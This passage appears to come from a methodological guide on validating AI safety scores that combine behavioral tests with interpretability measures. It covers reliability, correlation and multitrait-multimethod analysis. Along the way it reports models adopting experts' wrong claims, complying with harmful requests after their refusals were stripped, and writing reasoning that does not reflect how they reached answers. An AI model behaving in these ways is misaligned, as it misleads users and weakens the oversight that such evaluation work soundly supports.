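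This is strong evidence that internal measurements can predict behavior when researchers match the target and clean up the items. However, Llama gave only 49 unsafe responses in 1,000, and the labels come from other models rather than people. The 0.983 also doesn't show how much the repairs helped, because the probes, responses and labels changed along with the items.

Response length can mislead in a similar way. In a scenario that varied the persona in the conversation, the probe's average advantage was +0.204. But a classifier that used only response length reached an AUROC of 0.995 on Llama, compared with 0.728 for the probe. The length classifier also beat the probe on two of the other three models. If a probe and a behavioral measure both track length, they will agree even if neither measures safety.

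In the running example, B depends heavily on how the prompt is arranged. Nguyen and colleagues tested six arrangements, four with one expert and two with a pair of experts who agree. Llama-3.0-8B-Instruct adopted the wrong claim 66.8% of the time in one single-expert arrangement and 96.1% in one with two experts. Putting the expert's claim after the credentials instead of before them, with the same wording, raised adoption by 2.6 to 9.9 percentage points across the five models. An auditor who measured B with two experts and I with one could easily mistake the effect of the arrangement for a disagreement between behavior and internals.

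### The same level

Response-level evidence is about differences between responses, such as whether a measure is higher when a model gives in to an expert than when it resists, and model-level evidence is about differences between models. A merged safety score ranks models, but most of the evidence for the attribution share in the running example is response-level.

Nguyen and colleagues took 285 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and had the expert endorse each of the three wrong options in turn. This gave 855 prompts per arrangement, or 25,650 items across six arrangements and five models of about 8 billion parameters each. The researchers called a response sycophantic if the model chose the expert's option and resistant if it chose the correct one.

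They then computed attribution scores with a method called Integrated Gradients. A logit is the raw score that a model assigns to a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The method explains the logit of the answer that the model chose:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the prompt, x′ is a baseline input, and F is the logit. The method moves from the baseline to the prompt in small steps, as α goes from 0 to 1. It measures how sensitive the logit is to the number xᵢ at each step, averages these sensitivities, and multiplies the average by the total change in xᵢ. Each token corresponds to many of these numbers, and adding up the results for all of them gives the token's attribution score. A positive score means the token pushed the model toward its answer, and a negative score means it pushed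 the model away.

Nguyen and colleagues use these scores to compute the Authority Share Index:

ASI = E / (E + Q)

E is the sum of the positive scores in the expert's text, and Q is the same sum for the question and its options. In the running example, I is the average of this attribution share.

The index leaves out negative scores, which about half of all tokens have. Nguyen and colleagues tried a version that included them, but its denominator could approach zero and make the result unstable. That version also found significant differences between sycophantic and resistant responses in 31 of 75 comparisons, compared with 57 when negative scores were left out. Stability is a good reason to leave them out, but better separation is a weaker one, because choosing a formula on that basis makes it easier for the index to pass the test that follows.

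The index was higher on average for sycophantic responses than for resistant ones in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and arrangement, and the difference was statistically significant in 24. The table shows each model's adoption rate in the default single-expert arrangement and its largest effect size (the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation).

| Model | Wrong claims adopted | Largest effect size | Arrangements with a significant difference |
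|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 83.4% | 0.47 | 3 of 6 |
| Llama-3.0-8B-Instruct | 75.7% | 1.74 | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | 1.09 | 6 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9% | 0.40 | 3 of 6 |
| Llama-3.0-8B | 38.2% | 0.71 | 6 of 6 |

The index works least well on the two Llama-3.1 models, including the one that gives in most often.

Nguyen and colleagues also used the attribution scores to change how the models behaved. They found the five tokens with the highest scores in each sycophantic response, measured how removing those tokens changed the model's activations, and used the average change to steer the model away from deference. The models adopted wrong claims less often in all 30 combinations, with the rate falling from 96.1% to 25.1% in one case. This suggests the attribution scores identify something that affects behavior. But a model that guessed at random among four options would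 also match the expert's claim 25% of the time, so the drop alone doesn't show that the steered model had gone back to working out the answer.

Nguyen and colleagues don't discuss how far the index depends on the model's output, so the inference here is this reference's own. Because F is the logit of the chosen answer, the index is calculated for the expert's option when the model gives in and for a different option when it resists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the expert's text always adds 2 to the logit of the expert's option, A, and nothing to that of the correct option, D. If the text of the question adds 1.5 to A and 3 to D, the model chooses A by 3.5 to 3, and the index is 2/3.5, or about 0.57. If another question adds 1.5 to A and 4 to D, the model chooses D and the index is 0, even though the expert's text had the same effect on both logits as before.

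I is therefore not independent of B. The two could correlate across models only because the attribution follows the chosen answer. That correlation would be a method effect, not evidence of a shared tendency to defer. An auditor could reduce the problem by always explaining the same quantity, such as the logit of the expert's option minus the logit of the correct one. Some dependence would remain, since that difference largely determines which answer the model gives.

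We also infer that an index can separate sycophantic from resistant responses within each model and still rank the models wrongly. In the earlier invented example, Model X adopts the wrong claim twice as often as Model Y but has half the attribution share. Suppose X averages 0.42 on sycophantic responses and 0.32 on resistant ones, while Y averages 0.86 and 0.76. (These numbers are also invented, and they assume every response is either sycophantic or resistant.) The index is 0.10 higher for sycophantic responses in both models, but its overall average is lower for X, the more sycophantic model. Nguyen and colleagues don't report whether models with a higher average index adopt more wrong claims, and five models would be too few to establish this.

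*Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) reports a reversal of this kind, known as Simpson's paradox. It compared an internal measure of similarity between languages with how well the ability to find names in text carried over from one language to another. The correlation was +0.60, +0.37 and +0.51 within three models, but −0.18 when the data were pooled, because the model with the highest average on the internal measure had the worst average performance.

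The Authority Share Index might still help a reviewer find individual answers that relied on an expert's say-so. An auditor needs evidence from many models before using it in a model-level score.

### Reliability

A measure can separate two conditions well but rank individuals poorly because the individuals hardly differ. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) studied this problem in *The reliability paradox*, using psychological tests such as the Stroop task, in which people name the ink color of a word that may spell a different color. People are slower when the word and the ink conflict, and a large replication project found this effect in every attempt. But when Hedge and colleagues tested people twice, three weeks apart, popular tasks of this kind had reliabilities of only about 0.2 to 0.7.

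Reliability here means how consistently a measure ranks individuals:

reliability = variance between individuals / (variance between individuals + variance between sessions + error variance)

If conflicting words slow everyone by about the same amount, the effect is easy to demonstrate, but the test has little real variation to detect. For a merged score, the individuals are models, so finding the same pattern in 29 of 30 combinations is not evidence for or against the reliability of I. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* points out that low reliability also weakens comparisons between groups. An unreliable I would therefore weaken a comparison between base and instruction-tuned models.

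Measures of what language models output vary widely in reliability. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) measured stereotyping with two random sets of paraphrases and found that the two resulting rankings of stereotypes had correlations between 0.6 and 0.7. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found reliabilities between 0.927 and 0.995 for questionnaires that models answered about themselves. Those questionnaires consistently measure how models describe themselves, which, as the title indicates, is not the same as how they behave.

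Internal measures can be much less reliable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) examined systems in which one language model explains what a feature inside another responds to, and automated tests score the explanation. When the researchers drew a new sample of text, the reliability of the scores ranged from −0.08 to 0.35, where values near zero mean the ranking is mostly noise. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that an attribution method based on integrated gradients picks out significantly different parts of a model when researchers resample the data. It proposes an alternative that is at least as stable.

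More data won't fix every kind of instability. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) distinguishes between variation due to a limited sample and sensitivity to the researcher's choice of method and settings. An auditor who reruns the same attribution method on new prompts learns how much the results vary with the prompts, but not how much they depend on the method.

The failed triangulation gate in the Fujitsu audit shows how much the method can matter. Li and colleagues estimated the size of an intervention's effect on each prompt in three ways:

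- **Steering** pushes the activations along a direction found by logistic regression.
- **Attribution patching** uses gradients to estimate what would happen if researchers replaced some activations with those from another prompt.
- **Distributed alignment search** looks for a direction in the activations that controls the output when researchers change it.

Results from steering and distributed alignment search correlated at 0.44 to 0.80, depending on the model, though the two methods are closely related. Results from attribution patching correlated with those from either method at only −0.20 to +0.05. An auditor who built I from attribution patching could therefore rank the prompts quite differently from one who used steering.

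A model can fail the gate even when interventions change its behavior. In a separate check, interventions changed refusal rates by 70.8 percentage points on Llama and 45.8 on Gemma, yet both models failed the gate. Li and colleagues say the agreement requirement itself needs calibration.

When auditors know the reliability of both parts, they can estimate how strongly the parts would correlate without random error. Charles Spearman's correction, which dates from 1904, divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities:

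corrected correlation = r(B, I) / √(reliability of B × reliability of I)

For example, suppose B and I correlate at 0.40 across models, with reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.50. The square root of 0.80 × 0.50 is about 0.63, so the corrected correlation is 0.40 / 0.63, which is also about 0.63. The relationship might be fairly strong and look modest only because of measurement noise.

The correction doesn't make I more reliable, so a merged score would still contain all the noise in I. Collecting more items is a better remedy. If errors on different items are independent, using k times as many items changes a reliability of r to kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Four times as many items would raise the reliability of I from 0.50 to 0.80, and the auditor should then observe a correlation of about 0.51 instead of 0.40.

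The number of items also matters for comparing studies. In *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023) argue that a task's reliability can't be stated without the number of trials. They also argue that testing more people with only a few trials each makes researchers very confident in a biased estimate. Testing 100 models on ten prompts each would have the same problem.

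Spearman's correction becomes erratic when reliability is low. Rouder and colleagues simulated tests with realistic amounts of noise and a true correlation of 0.80. The corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% were above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. An auditor should therefore report both the corrected and uncorrected correlations, with the uncertainty in each.

The correction can also be badly wrong when B and I share errors. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, derive what happens in this case. If the two measures have equal amounts of error, then

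observed correlation = (ρ + s) / (1 + u + s)

where ρ is the true correlation, s is the variance of the error that the measures share, and u is the variance of the error that is separate in each. Both variances are relative to the variance of the true values. Suppose that ρ is 0.20, s is 0.75 and u is 0.25. (These values are invented.) The observed correlation is then 0.475. Half of the variance in each measure is error, so both reliabilities are 0.50, and Spearman's formula gives a corrected correlation of 0.95. The correction treats all the error as noise that weakened the relationship, when most of it was creating the appearance of one.

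Shared error is a risk for the sycophancy score because B and I come from the same responses. If the sampled questions happen to include topics on which one model is unusually weak, that model may give in to the expert more often, and both B and I may rise. An auditor can check for this by splitting the questions at random and correlating B from one half with I from the other. If this correlation is much lower than the correlation within each half, shared error is probably inflating the agreement. The split won't reveal an error that affects both halves alike, such as a tendency for B and I to rise with the length of the expert's text.

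## Testing whether the two kinds of evidence agree

Once B and I have the same target and use comparable items, an auditor can test whether they agree across models. Psychologists use the term "convergent validity" for agreement between different methods of measuring the same property. The test matters only if the auditor justifies merging B and I by claiming that both reflect a single tendency to defer.

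### Running the test

The auditor computes B and I for every model and correlates the two scores across models. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. It suits the merging formula, which adds the values themselves, but one extreme model can change the correlation a lot. Spearman's correlation uses only the models' ranks, so extreme values matter less. The auditor should report both correlations and recompute them with one model left out at a time.

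*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the need for such checks. The researchers measured how well a model's written reasoning keeps pace with the answer forming in its activations, for 35 combinations of five models and seven benchmarks. Where it kept pace less well, writing out the reasoning tended to improve accuracy more. The Pearson correlation was −0.42, and the chance of a correlation at least this strong if no relation existed was 0.012 (the p-value). But the Spearman correlation was only −0.25, and when the researchers left out one benchmark, the Pearson correlation became +0.09.

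A correlation from a small number of models is also very uncertain. To get an approximate 95% interval, the auditor converts the correlation r to another scale, adds and subtracts a margin that depends on the number of models n, and converts both ends back:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

ends of the interval: z ± 1.96 / √(n − 3)

r = (e²ᶻ − 1) / (e²ᶻ + 1)

The table shows the interval around an observed correlation of 0.50.

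| Number of models | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.68 to 0.96 |
| 14 | −0.04 to 0.81 |
| 30 | 0.17 to 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 |

Adding prompts makes each model's scores more precise, but it doesn't increase n. The 25,650 items Nguyen and colleagues used came from five models, so a correlation across those models would belong in the first row. The formula also assumes the models are independent. Five fine-tuned versions of one model probably share many of its quirks, so an auditor learns less from them than from five unrelated models.

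In an invented example, an auditor finds a correlation of 0.40 between B and I across 30 models. The interval runs from 0.05 to 0.66, so the true agreement could be almost nil or fairly strong. The auditor should choose a minimum correlation in advance and require the lower end of the interval to exceed it, because it would be easy to call this result a success after the fact.

### Why a composite always agrees with its own parts

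An auditor might try to validate the merged score M by showing that it correlates well with B and with I. This proves nothing, because M contains both of them. Suppose B and I are standardized, so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and they correlate at r. If M is their average, then

Cov(B, M) = (1 + r) / 2

Var(M) = (1 + r) / 2

A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of B is 1, so

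corr(B, M) = √[(1 + r) / 2]

and the same holds for I. When r is 0, this is 0.71. An auditor could replace I with random numbers and still expect M to correlate at about 0.71 with B.

Unequal weights raise one of the two correlations further. If r is 0 and B gets 70% of the weight, M correlates at 0.92 with B and 0.39 with I. An auditor could therefore produce almost any correlation between M and B by changing the weights.

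The correlation between B and I is more informative. If both parts measure the same property equally well and their errors are unrelated, the reliability of their average is

reliability of M = 2r / (1 + r)

This is the earlier formula for adding test items, with the number of items doubled. Reliability here is the share of M's variance that comes from what B and I have in common. Its square root is the correlation between M and the property.

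| Correlation between B and I | Correlation of M with each part | Reliability of M | Correlation of M with the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

At r = 0.2, M still correlates well with B and I, but two-thirds of its variance is error or specific to one of them. In the invented example with 30 models, the reliability of M would be about 0.57, and the interval for r gives a range of about 0.1 to 0.8 for that reliability. If B and I share errors, as they can when they come from the same responses, these figures will be too high.

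### The dispute over bias metrics

Researchers studying social bias in word embeddings have already argued at length about whether internal and behavioral measures agree. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, and many language systems used them as input. Intrinsic metrics (roughly I) measure bias in the embeddings themselves, and extrinsic metrics (roughly B) measure it in the output of a system that uses them.

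The most common intrinsic metric was the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It uses two sets of target words, such as words for math and for art, and two sets of attribute words, such as male and female words. For each target word t, it computes

s(t) = average similarity to male words − average similarity to female words

where similarity is the cosine of the angle between two words' lists of numbers. WEAT is the average of s for the math words minus the average for the art words, divided by the standard deviation of s over all of them. A large value means that the embeddings associate math with men and art with women.

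Many researchers tried to reduce bias in embeddings, assuming this would make applications fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, found no earlier work confirming this. They trained embeddings, made them more or less biased, and used them to build two kinds of application. They built hate speech detectors in English and Spanish, and systems that identify which person a pronoun refers to in English only. Across hundreds of trained models, they found a moderately high correlation between embedding bias and application bias in a handful of conditions, and no correlation or a negative one in most. They advised researchers to test applications for bias directly.

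*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar test on 19 language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. For each metric, the researchers measured how much a model's scores varied between groups defined by gender, race or religion. The 24 correlations between intrinsic and extrinsic metrics of toxicity and sentiment ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and few were significantly positive.

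Cao and colleagues then looked for mismatches in what the metrics measured. One intrinsic metric used pleasant and unpleasant words, while several extrinsic metrics measured toxicity. When they substituted toxic and non-toxic words, eight of the nine correlations with toxicity metrics rose and the other stayed the same. One rose from 0.21 to 0.91, but another rose only from −0.12 to 0.04, and many remained statistically insignificant. Some extrinsic metrics required a model to generate text, so only 12 of the 19 models could be tested on them. With 12 models, a correlation of at least 0.41 in either direction would appear by chance about one time in five if the metrics were unrelated. The study is therefore better evidence that agreement is unreliable than that any particular pair of metrics disagrees.

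The choice of test data can also determine the result. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) used models that predict a person's occupation from a short biography. Their intrinsic metric was how easily a probe could extract gender from the models' internal representations. Its squared correlation with the extrinsic metric was 0.567 when they computed both on the biographies, but only 0.025 when they computed the intrinsic metric on sentences about people in stereotyped jobs instead.

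Orgad and Belinkov conclude that an intrinsic metric should use data close to the model's task. That is reasonable, since gender information in biographies may matter more for classifying biographies. But the same result could arise if quirks of the shared biographies affected both metrics in the same way. To test this, researchers could compute each metric on a different random half of the biographies. If the metrics still agree, the agreement didn't come from using the same biographies for both.

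Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, reexamined the original finding and noticed that the intrinsic and extrinsic metrics had often measured different biases. WEAT's word lists covered subjects such as math and art, whereas the pronoun test was about jobs. They created 45 embeddings with varying amounts of bias and computed WEAT with job words taken from the pronoun test. The Spearman correlations between WEAT and bias in the pronoun system were between 0.83 and 0.91 with these words, compared with between −0.22 and 0.11 with the old lists.

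Matching the words didn't help with hate speech, where the correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggest that a hateful word doesn't necessarily make a message hateful, so a metric that examines words one at a time may miss what the detector responds to. They also warn against replacing the pronoun test with WEAT, because embeddings with a WEAT score of 0 still showed a performance gap of about 0.1.

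The correlations are high, but they might be weaker for unadjusted embeddings. Before testing the job words, Katô and Miyao adjusted the bias of the embeddings using an expanded list of those same words, so the embeddings differed mainly in the associations that both metrics measure. The correlations are good evidence that the metrics respond to the same change, but unadjusted embeddings might differ in many other ways.

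The dispute suggests that a low correlation between mismatched measures is weak evidence about a merged score, and that matched measures can agree strongly on one task and not at all on another. If the measures agree on whether a model adopts an expert's wrong claims, an auditor therefore can't assume they also agree on another behavior, such as flattery.

### Activations and compliance in 14 models

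More recent work has compared activations directly with safety-relevant behavior. Messenger's 14-model study, introduced earlier, is close to the test an auditor would run because it gives each model both an internal score, the separation between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and a behavioral score, its rate of compliance with 20 harmful requests. Messenger measured compliance by looking for refusal phrases at the start of each response.

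The Pearson correlation of −0.546 has a p-value of 0.043. Messenger doesn't give an interval for it, but the formula above gives a range of about −0.83 to −0.02, so the true relationship could be strong or almost absent. The interval is probably too narrow because five of the 14 models are versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The Spearman correlation was weaker, at −0.423, and not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

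Messenger measured separation for three safety concepts. Using each model's lowest separation across the three, instead of its separation for harmful content, gave correlations of −0.505 and −0.273. Neither was significant, so an auditor who had chosen this measure in advance would have reported a failed test.

Two models weaken the correlation considerably. One is the "uncensored" model described earlier. The other is a version of Gemma whose maker had tried to remove its refusals, which also passed the scan but complied with every request. Without these two, the Pearson correlation recomputed from the published values is about −0.74. But there is no good reason to exclude them, since models that look safe inside and behave badly are the most important ones for a safety score to catch.

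The published values also suggest that the correlation comes mostly from the difference between models that passed the scan and models that did not. The eight that passed had an average compliance rate of 50%, and the six that did not averaged 88%. Within the first group the correlation is only about −0.14, and within the second it is positive. These groups are too small to establish much, but they give no sign that the separation ranks models within either one. The measure may help identify models that lack safety training without helping to rank those that have it.

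### Measures of faithful reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. The reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached the answer. Researchers have proposed many ways to measure faithfulness, some based on the text and others on the model's internals, so faithfulness is a useful case for testing whether measures with the same label agree.

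Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed an internal measure in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*. They run a model once on a question alone and once on the question with the model's written reasoning. A tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into features, which they treat as concepts. They then remove the features that are active in both runs and record how far the probability of the answer drops. A large drop suggests that the reasoning draws on concepts that drive the answer. Removing the same number of other features had little effect, which is good evidence that the shared ones matter.

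Wang and colleagues compared this measure with existing ones, using Llama-3.1-8B and a set of logic questions. The Spearman correlation was about 0.10 with measures that shorten or alter the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes. It was 0.25 with a measure that makes the model unlearn the knowledge in each step, and 0.30 with one that compares the written reasoning with the model's internal circuits. These correlations are across questions within one model, so they don't show whether the measures would rank different models in the same order.

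Wang and colleagues define the circuit-based score so that higher values mean less faithful reasoning, and they don't mention reversing it for the comparison. If they didn't reverse it, the last figure, a positive correlation of 0.30, suggests that the two kinds of evidence disagree.

They regard the low correlations as expected, because the measures capture different dimensions of faithfulness. That may be true, but low correlations alone can't confirm it, since measures that didn't capture faithfulness at all would also correlate weakly.

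Internal measures don't necessarily agree with each other either. Wang and colleagues also measured how much the active concepts in the two runs overlap. Of the responses with above-median overlap, 54% had an above-median causal effect, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The study of performative reasoning by Li and colleagues compared two other measures across 56 model-benchmark pairs: how often the written reasoning and the activations agree about whether the model has reached its answer, and how often the activations show an answer by the midpoint of the reasoning. The Spearman correlation between them was 0.048. Both measures use the same readout of the activations, so this isn't a test of behavior against internals, but it does show that sharing a source of data doesn't guarantee agreement.

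Agreement is much easier to find when researchers score one experiment in several ways. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) used three metrics to measure how much a model's answer changes after researchers interfere with its reasoning, and the metrics correlated at 0.67 or more. This is useful evidence that the findings don't depend on the scoring formula, but it doesn't establish convergent validity, which requires agreement between different methods.

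Other work supports the view that faithfulness measures aren't interchangeable. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that earlier researchers got different results when they applied different measures to the same data. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trained models to improve on one faithfulness metric and checked whether they also improved on others. It concludes that the metrics measure different aspects of faithfulness and that researchers should report them together.

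Researchers can sometimes check a measure against models whose ranking they already know. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) gave two models hard science questions with hints and kept the cases where the hint changed the answer. Four AI judges checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. It did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, so Qwen's reasoning was more faithful by this standard.

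Jia and colleagues then tested whether other measures would rank the two models in the same order. Gradient-based measures did, as did a measure of how well another model could predict the answer from the reasoning alone. But a measure called KL-Nec reversed the order. It records how far the probabilities of a model's answers shift when its written reasoning is hidden from it, on the theory that a larger shift means the model depends more on its reasoning. The shift was smaller for Qwen, and the difference was statistically significant.

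A statistically significant difference can point the wrong way, because significance means only that the two models reliably differ on the measure, whether or not it tracks faithfulness. Correct rankings also call for caution, because a measure unrelated to faithfulness would rank two models correctly half the time.

### Reading a low correlation

A low correlation between B and I has several possible explanations, and an auditor needs to test them before deciding what to do with the score.

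The simplest explanation is random error. The auditor can repeat both measurements on new prompts, estimate their reliability, and apply Spearman's correction. If the corrected correlation is high, more prompts should help. Random error probably isn't the main problem in Messenger's study. The published intervals imply a reliability of roughly 0.83 for the activation measure, and 20 requests per model imply at least 0.94 or so for the compliance rate. Correcting for both only strengthens the correlation from −0.55 to about −0.62. This calculation accounts for error from the choice of prompts but not from the choice of method.

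The models may also be too similar. If the auditor selects models in a way that narrows the spread of one measure, the correlation becomes

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where r is the correlation in the full range of models and u is the narrower standard deviation divided by the full one. A correlation of 0.60 falls to about 0.35 when the spread is half as large. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with even scatter around it. To test this explanation, the auditor can add models that differ more widely in how often they defer. However, a few extreme models can produce a strong correlation that says nothing about the rest, as may have happened in Messenger's study. If people will use the score to compare ordinary commercial models, the correlation among those models matters most.

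The behavioral measure B and the interpretability measure I may have different targets, as WEAT and the pronoun test did. To check, the auditor can keep the models fixed, change one measure so that its target matches the other's, and see whether the correlation rises. For the sycophancy score, the auditor could compute I with the same experts, questions and prompt arrangement as B. If the correlation rises, the auditor can then split the questions at random between the two measures to see whether the rise comes from the shared target or from shared errors.

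Another possibility is that the property has several dimensions and each part of the composite captures a different one. Two measures can't reveal this, so the auditor needs several of each kind. For sycophancy, these could include how often a model drops correct answers when a user objects, how often it praises bad work, and internal measures taken during both. If the measures fall into groups, with strong correlations within each group and weak ones between groups, sycophancy probably has more than one dimension, and separate scores would describe it better. Even without internal measures, poor agreement between behavioral tests can be a warning sign, as in the 56-benchmark comparison by Desai, Truong and colleagues.

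Finally, one part may not measure sycophancy at all. An auditor can test this by creating pairs of models in which one is known to be more sycophantic, for example by training one copy of a model to defer to experts and another to resist them. The auditor should use a behavioral test other than B to confirm that the training worked, because otherwise B would pass automatically. Several pairs are necessary because a measure unrelated to sycophancy has a 50% chance of ordering one pair correctly, but only about a 3% chance of ordering five independent pairs correctly. If B passes and I does no better than chance, I is probably the invalid part, and averaging it with B would make the score worse.

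## Testing whether the score measures this property and not another

B and I may correlate well across models without measuring deference. A weak model often doesn't know the answer to a hard question, so it may adopt an expert's wrong claim more often, which raises B, and draw more heavily on the expert's text, which raises I. The two would then correlate because both track general capability, whether or not models differ in their tendency to defer. To rule this out, an auditor needs evidence of discriminant validity, meaning that the score is distinguishable from measures of other properties.

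Psychologists have rejected tests for lack of evidence that they measure the intended property and not another. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its subtests, on remembering faces, sense of humor and recognizing mental states, correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another and at 0.29 to 0.48 with subtests of mental alertness, so there was no sign that the test measured a separate ability.

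### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Every test combines a property with a way of measuring it, and both affect the scores. Agreement that comes from a shared way of measuring is called a method effect. One of the studies that Campbell and Fiske review measured 57 people's attitudes toward authority. In interviews, attitudes toward fathers and attitudes toward bosses correlated at 0.64. Much of that correlation was probably a method effect rather than evidence of a general attitude toward authority, because attitudes toward bosses in the interviews correlated at −0.10 with attitudes toward bosses on a checklist of traits.

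To separate the effects of properties on scores from those of methods, researchers can measure at least two properties, each by at least two methods, and correlate every score with every other. The resulting multitrait-multimethod matrix contains four kinds of correlation.

| Pair of scores | Name in the literature | What can raise the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same property, same method | Monotrait-monomethod (reliability) | The property and the method |
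| Same property, different methods | Monotrait-heteromethod (validity) | The property |
| Different properties, same method | Heterotrait-monomethod | The method, and any real relation between the properties |
| Different properties, different methods | Heterotrait-heteromethod | Any real relation between the properties |

The last column assumes that the methods have nothing in common. Campbell and Fiske set out four criteria:

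1. Scores for the same property by different methods correlate well above zero. This is convergent validity, the subject of the previous section.
2. Those correlations are higher than the ones between scores that differ in both property and method.
3. They are also higher than the ones between different properties measured by the same method.
4. The properties relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the researchers use. This requires at least three properties, because two properties have only one relation between them.

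An auditor who measures only one property has no baseline for judging the agreement between B and I. A correlation of 0.60 between them looks good on its own, but less so if B also correlates at 0.60 with an internal measure of deception. If the auditor uses only one method, they can't tell whether two properties are related or the method makes them look related, which was the problem with the interviews.

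Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed the second criterion, obvious as it may seem. In one study, classmates rated schoolchildren on courtesy, honesty, poise and drive, and the children also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The classmates' ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, while the two measures of the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16.

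Even in a good matrix, the methods may share something that raises every correlation between them, so the auditor should look more at the differences between correlations than at their absolute size. The matrix can also distinguish a property only from the others in it. Campbell and Fiske give the example of social poise, which researchers could easily distinguish from an interest in art but should also distinguish from leadership.

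Whether a tendency counts as a method effect depends on what the test is for. A model's tendency to agree with any statement in the prompt would distort a test of its political opinions, but it is close to what a sycophancy test is meant to measure.

Later researchers turned the matrix into statistical models in which

score = (a × property) + (m × method) + error

and estimated the loadings a and m for every score. The most faithful version lets the properties correlate with one another and the methods do the same. According to Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, this version often fails to reach a solution or produces impossible ones, such as negative variances, even on data that researchers simulated to fit it. Simpler versions assume that methods are uncorrelated, drop one method, or treat method effects as correlated errors. They are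 easier to estimate but restrict what a method effect can look like, and experts don't agree on which to use.

An auditor with two properties and two methods can't estimate the full model, because it has ten unknowns (four property loadings, four method loadings and two correlations) and the matrix supplies only six correlations. Marsh and colleagues recommend returning to the original comparisons after correcting for measurement error, with several indicators for each combination of property and method. Their example uses data on 18,047 students, far more than the number of language models anyone could test.

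### A worked matrix for sycophancy and deception

Suppose an auditor measures sycophancy and deception, each with a behavioral test and a probe. The behavioral scores are B_S and B_D, and the average probe scores are I_S and I_D. The example uses probes for both properties because comparing two different methods, such as an attribution share for sycophancy and a probe for deception, would tend to hide any method effect that two similar probes share. All the correlations below are invented.

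| Pair of scores | What differs | Failing case | Passing case |
|---|---|---|---|
| B_S and I_S | Method | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| B_D and I_D | Method | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| B_S and B_D | Property | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| I_S and I_D | Property | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| B_S and I_D | Both | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| I_S and B_D | Both | 0.25 | 0.15 |

In the failing case, the sycophancy probe correlates at 0.35 with the behavioral test of sycophancy, but twice as strongly with the deception probe. The behavioral test correlates almost as strongly with the deception probe (0.30) as with the sycophancy probe. An auditor who saw only the 0.35 might accept it as modest agreement between the two sycophancy scores.

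Campbell and Fiske suggest a subtraction that gives the size of the method effects. Scores that differ in both property and method correlate at about 0.28 on average. If the scores are about equally reliable, sharing a behavioral method raises that correlation by roughly 0.28, and sharing a probe method raises it by roughly 0.43. In the passing case, the increases are about 0.13 and 0.18.

If the behavioral and internal methods have nothing in common, the auditor can also estimate how strongly the two underlying properties correlate:

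φ = √[r(B_S, I_D) × r(I_S, B_D)] / √[r(B_S, I_S) × r(B_D, I_D)]

The loadings cancel out of this ratio, which is about 0.73 in the failing case and 0.28 in the passing case. So the failing case has strong method effects, and the two properties may also be nearly the same thing in these models.

Merging makes matters worse. If every score is standardized, the average of B_S and I_S correlates with the average of B_D and I_D at

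(0.55 + 0.70 + 0.30 + 0.25) / √[(2 + 2 × 0.35)(2 + 2 × 0.40)] ≈ 0.65

The merged sycophancy score is therefore much closer to the merged deception score than its own two parts are to each other. In the passing case, the same calculation gives 0.31.

An auditor with the passing matrix can claim that the merged score measures something common to behavior and internals that isn't simply deception, at least among models like the ones tested. The matrix doesn't include general capability, so it doesn't show that the score is distinct from it. An auditor with the failing matrix shouldn't publish a merged sycophancy score. The four separate scores may still be useful, for instance if the behavioral ones cover situations that matter in deployment, but the auditor should describe each by its method as well as its property.

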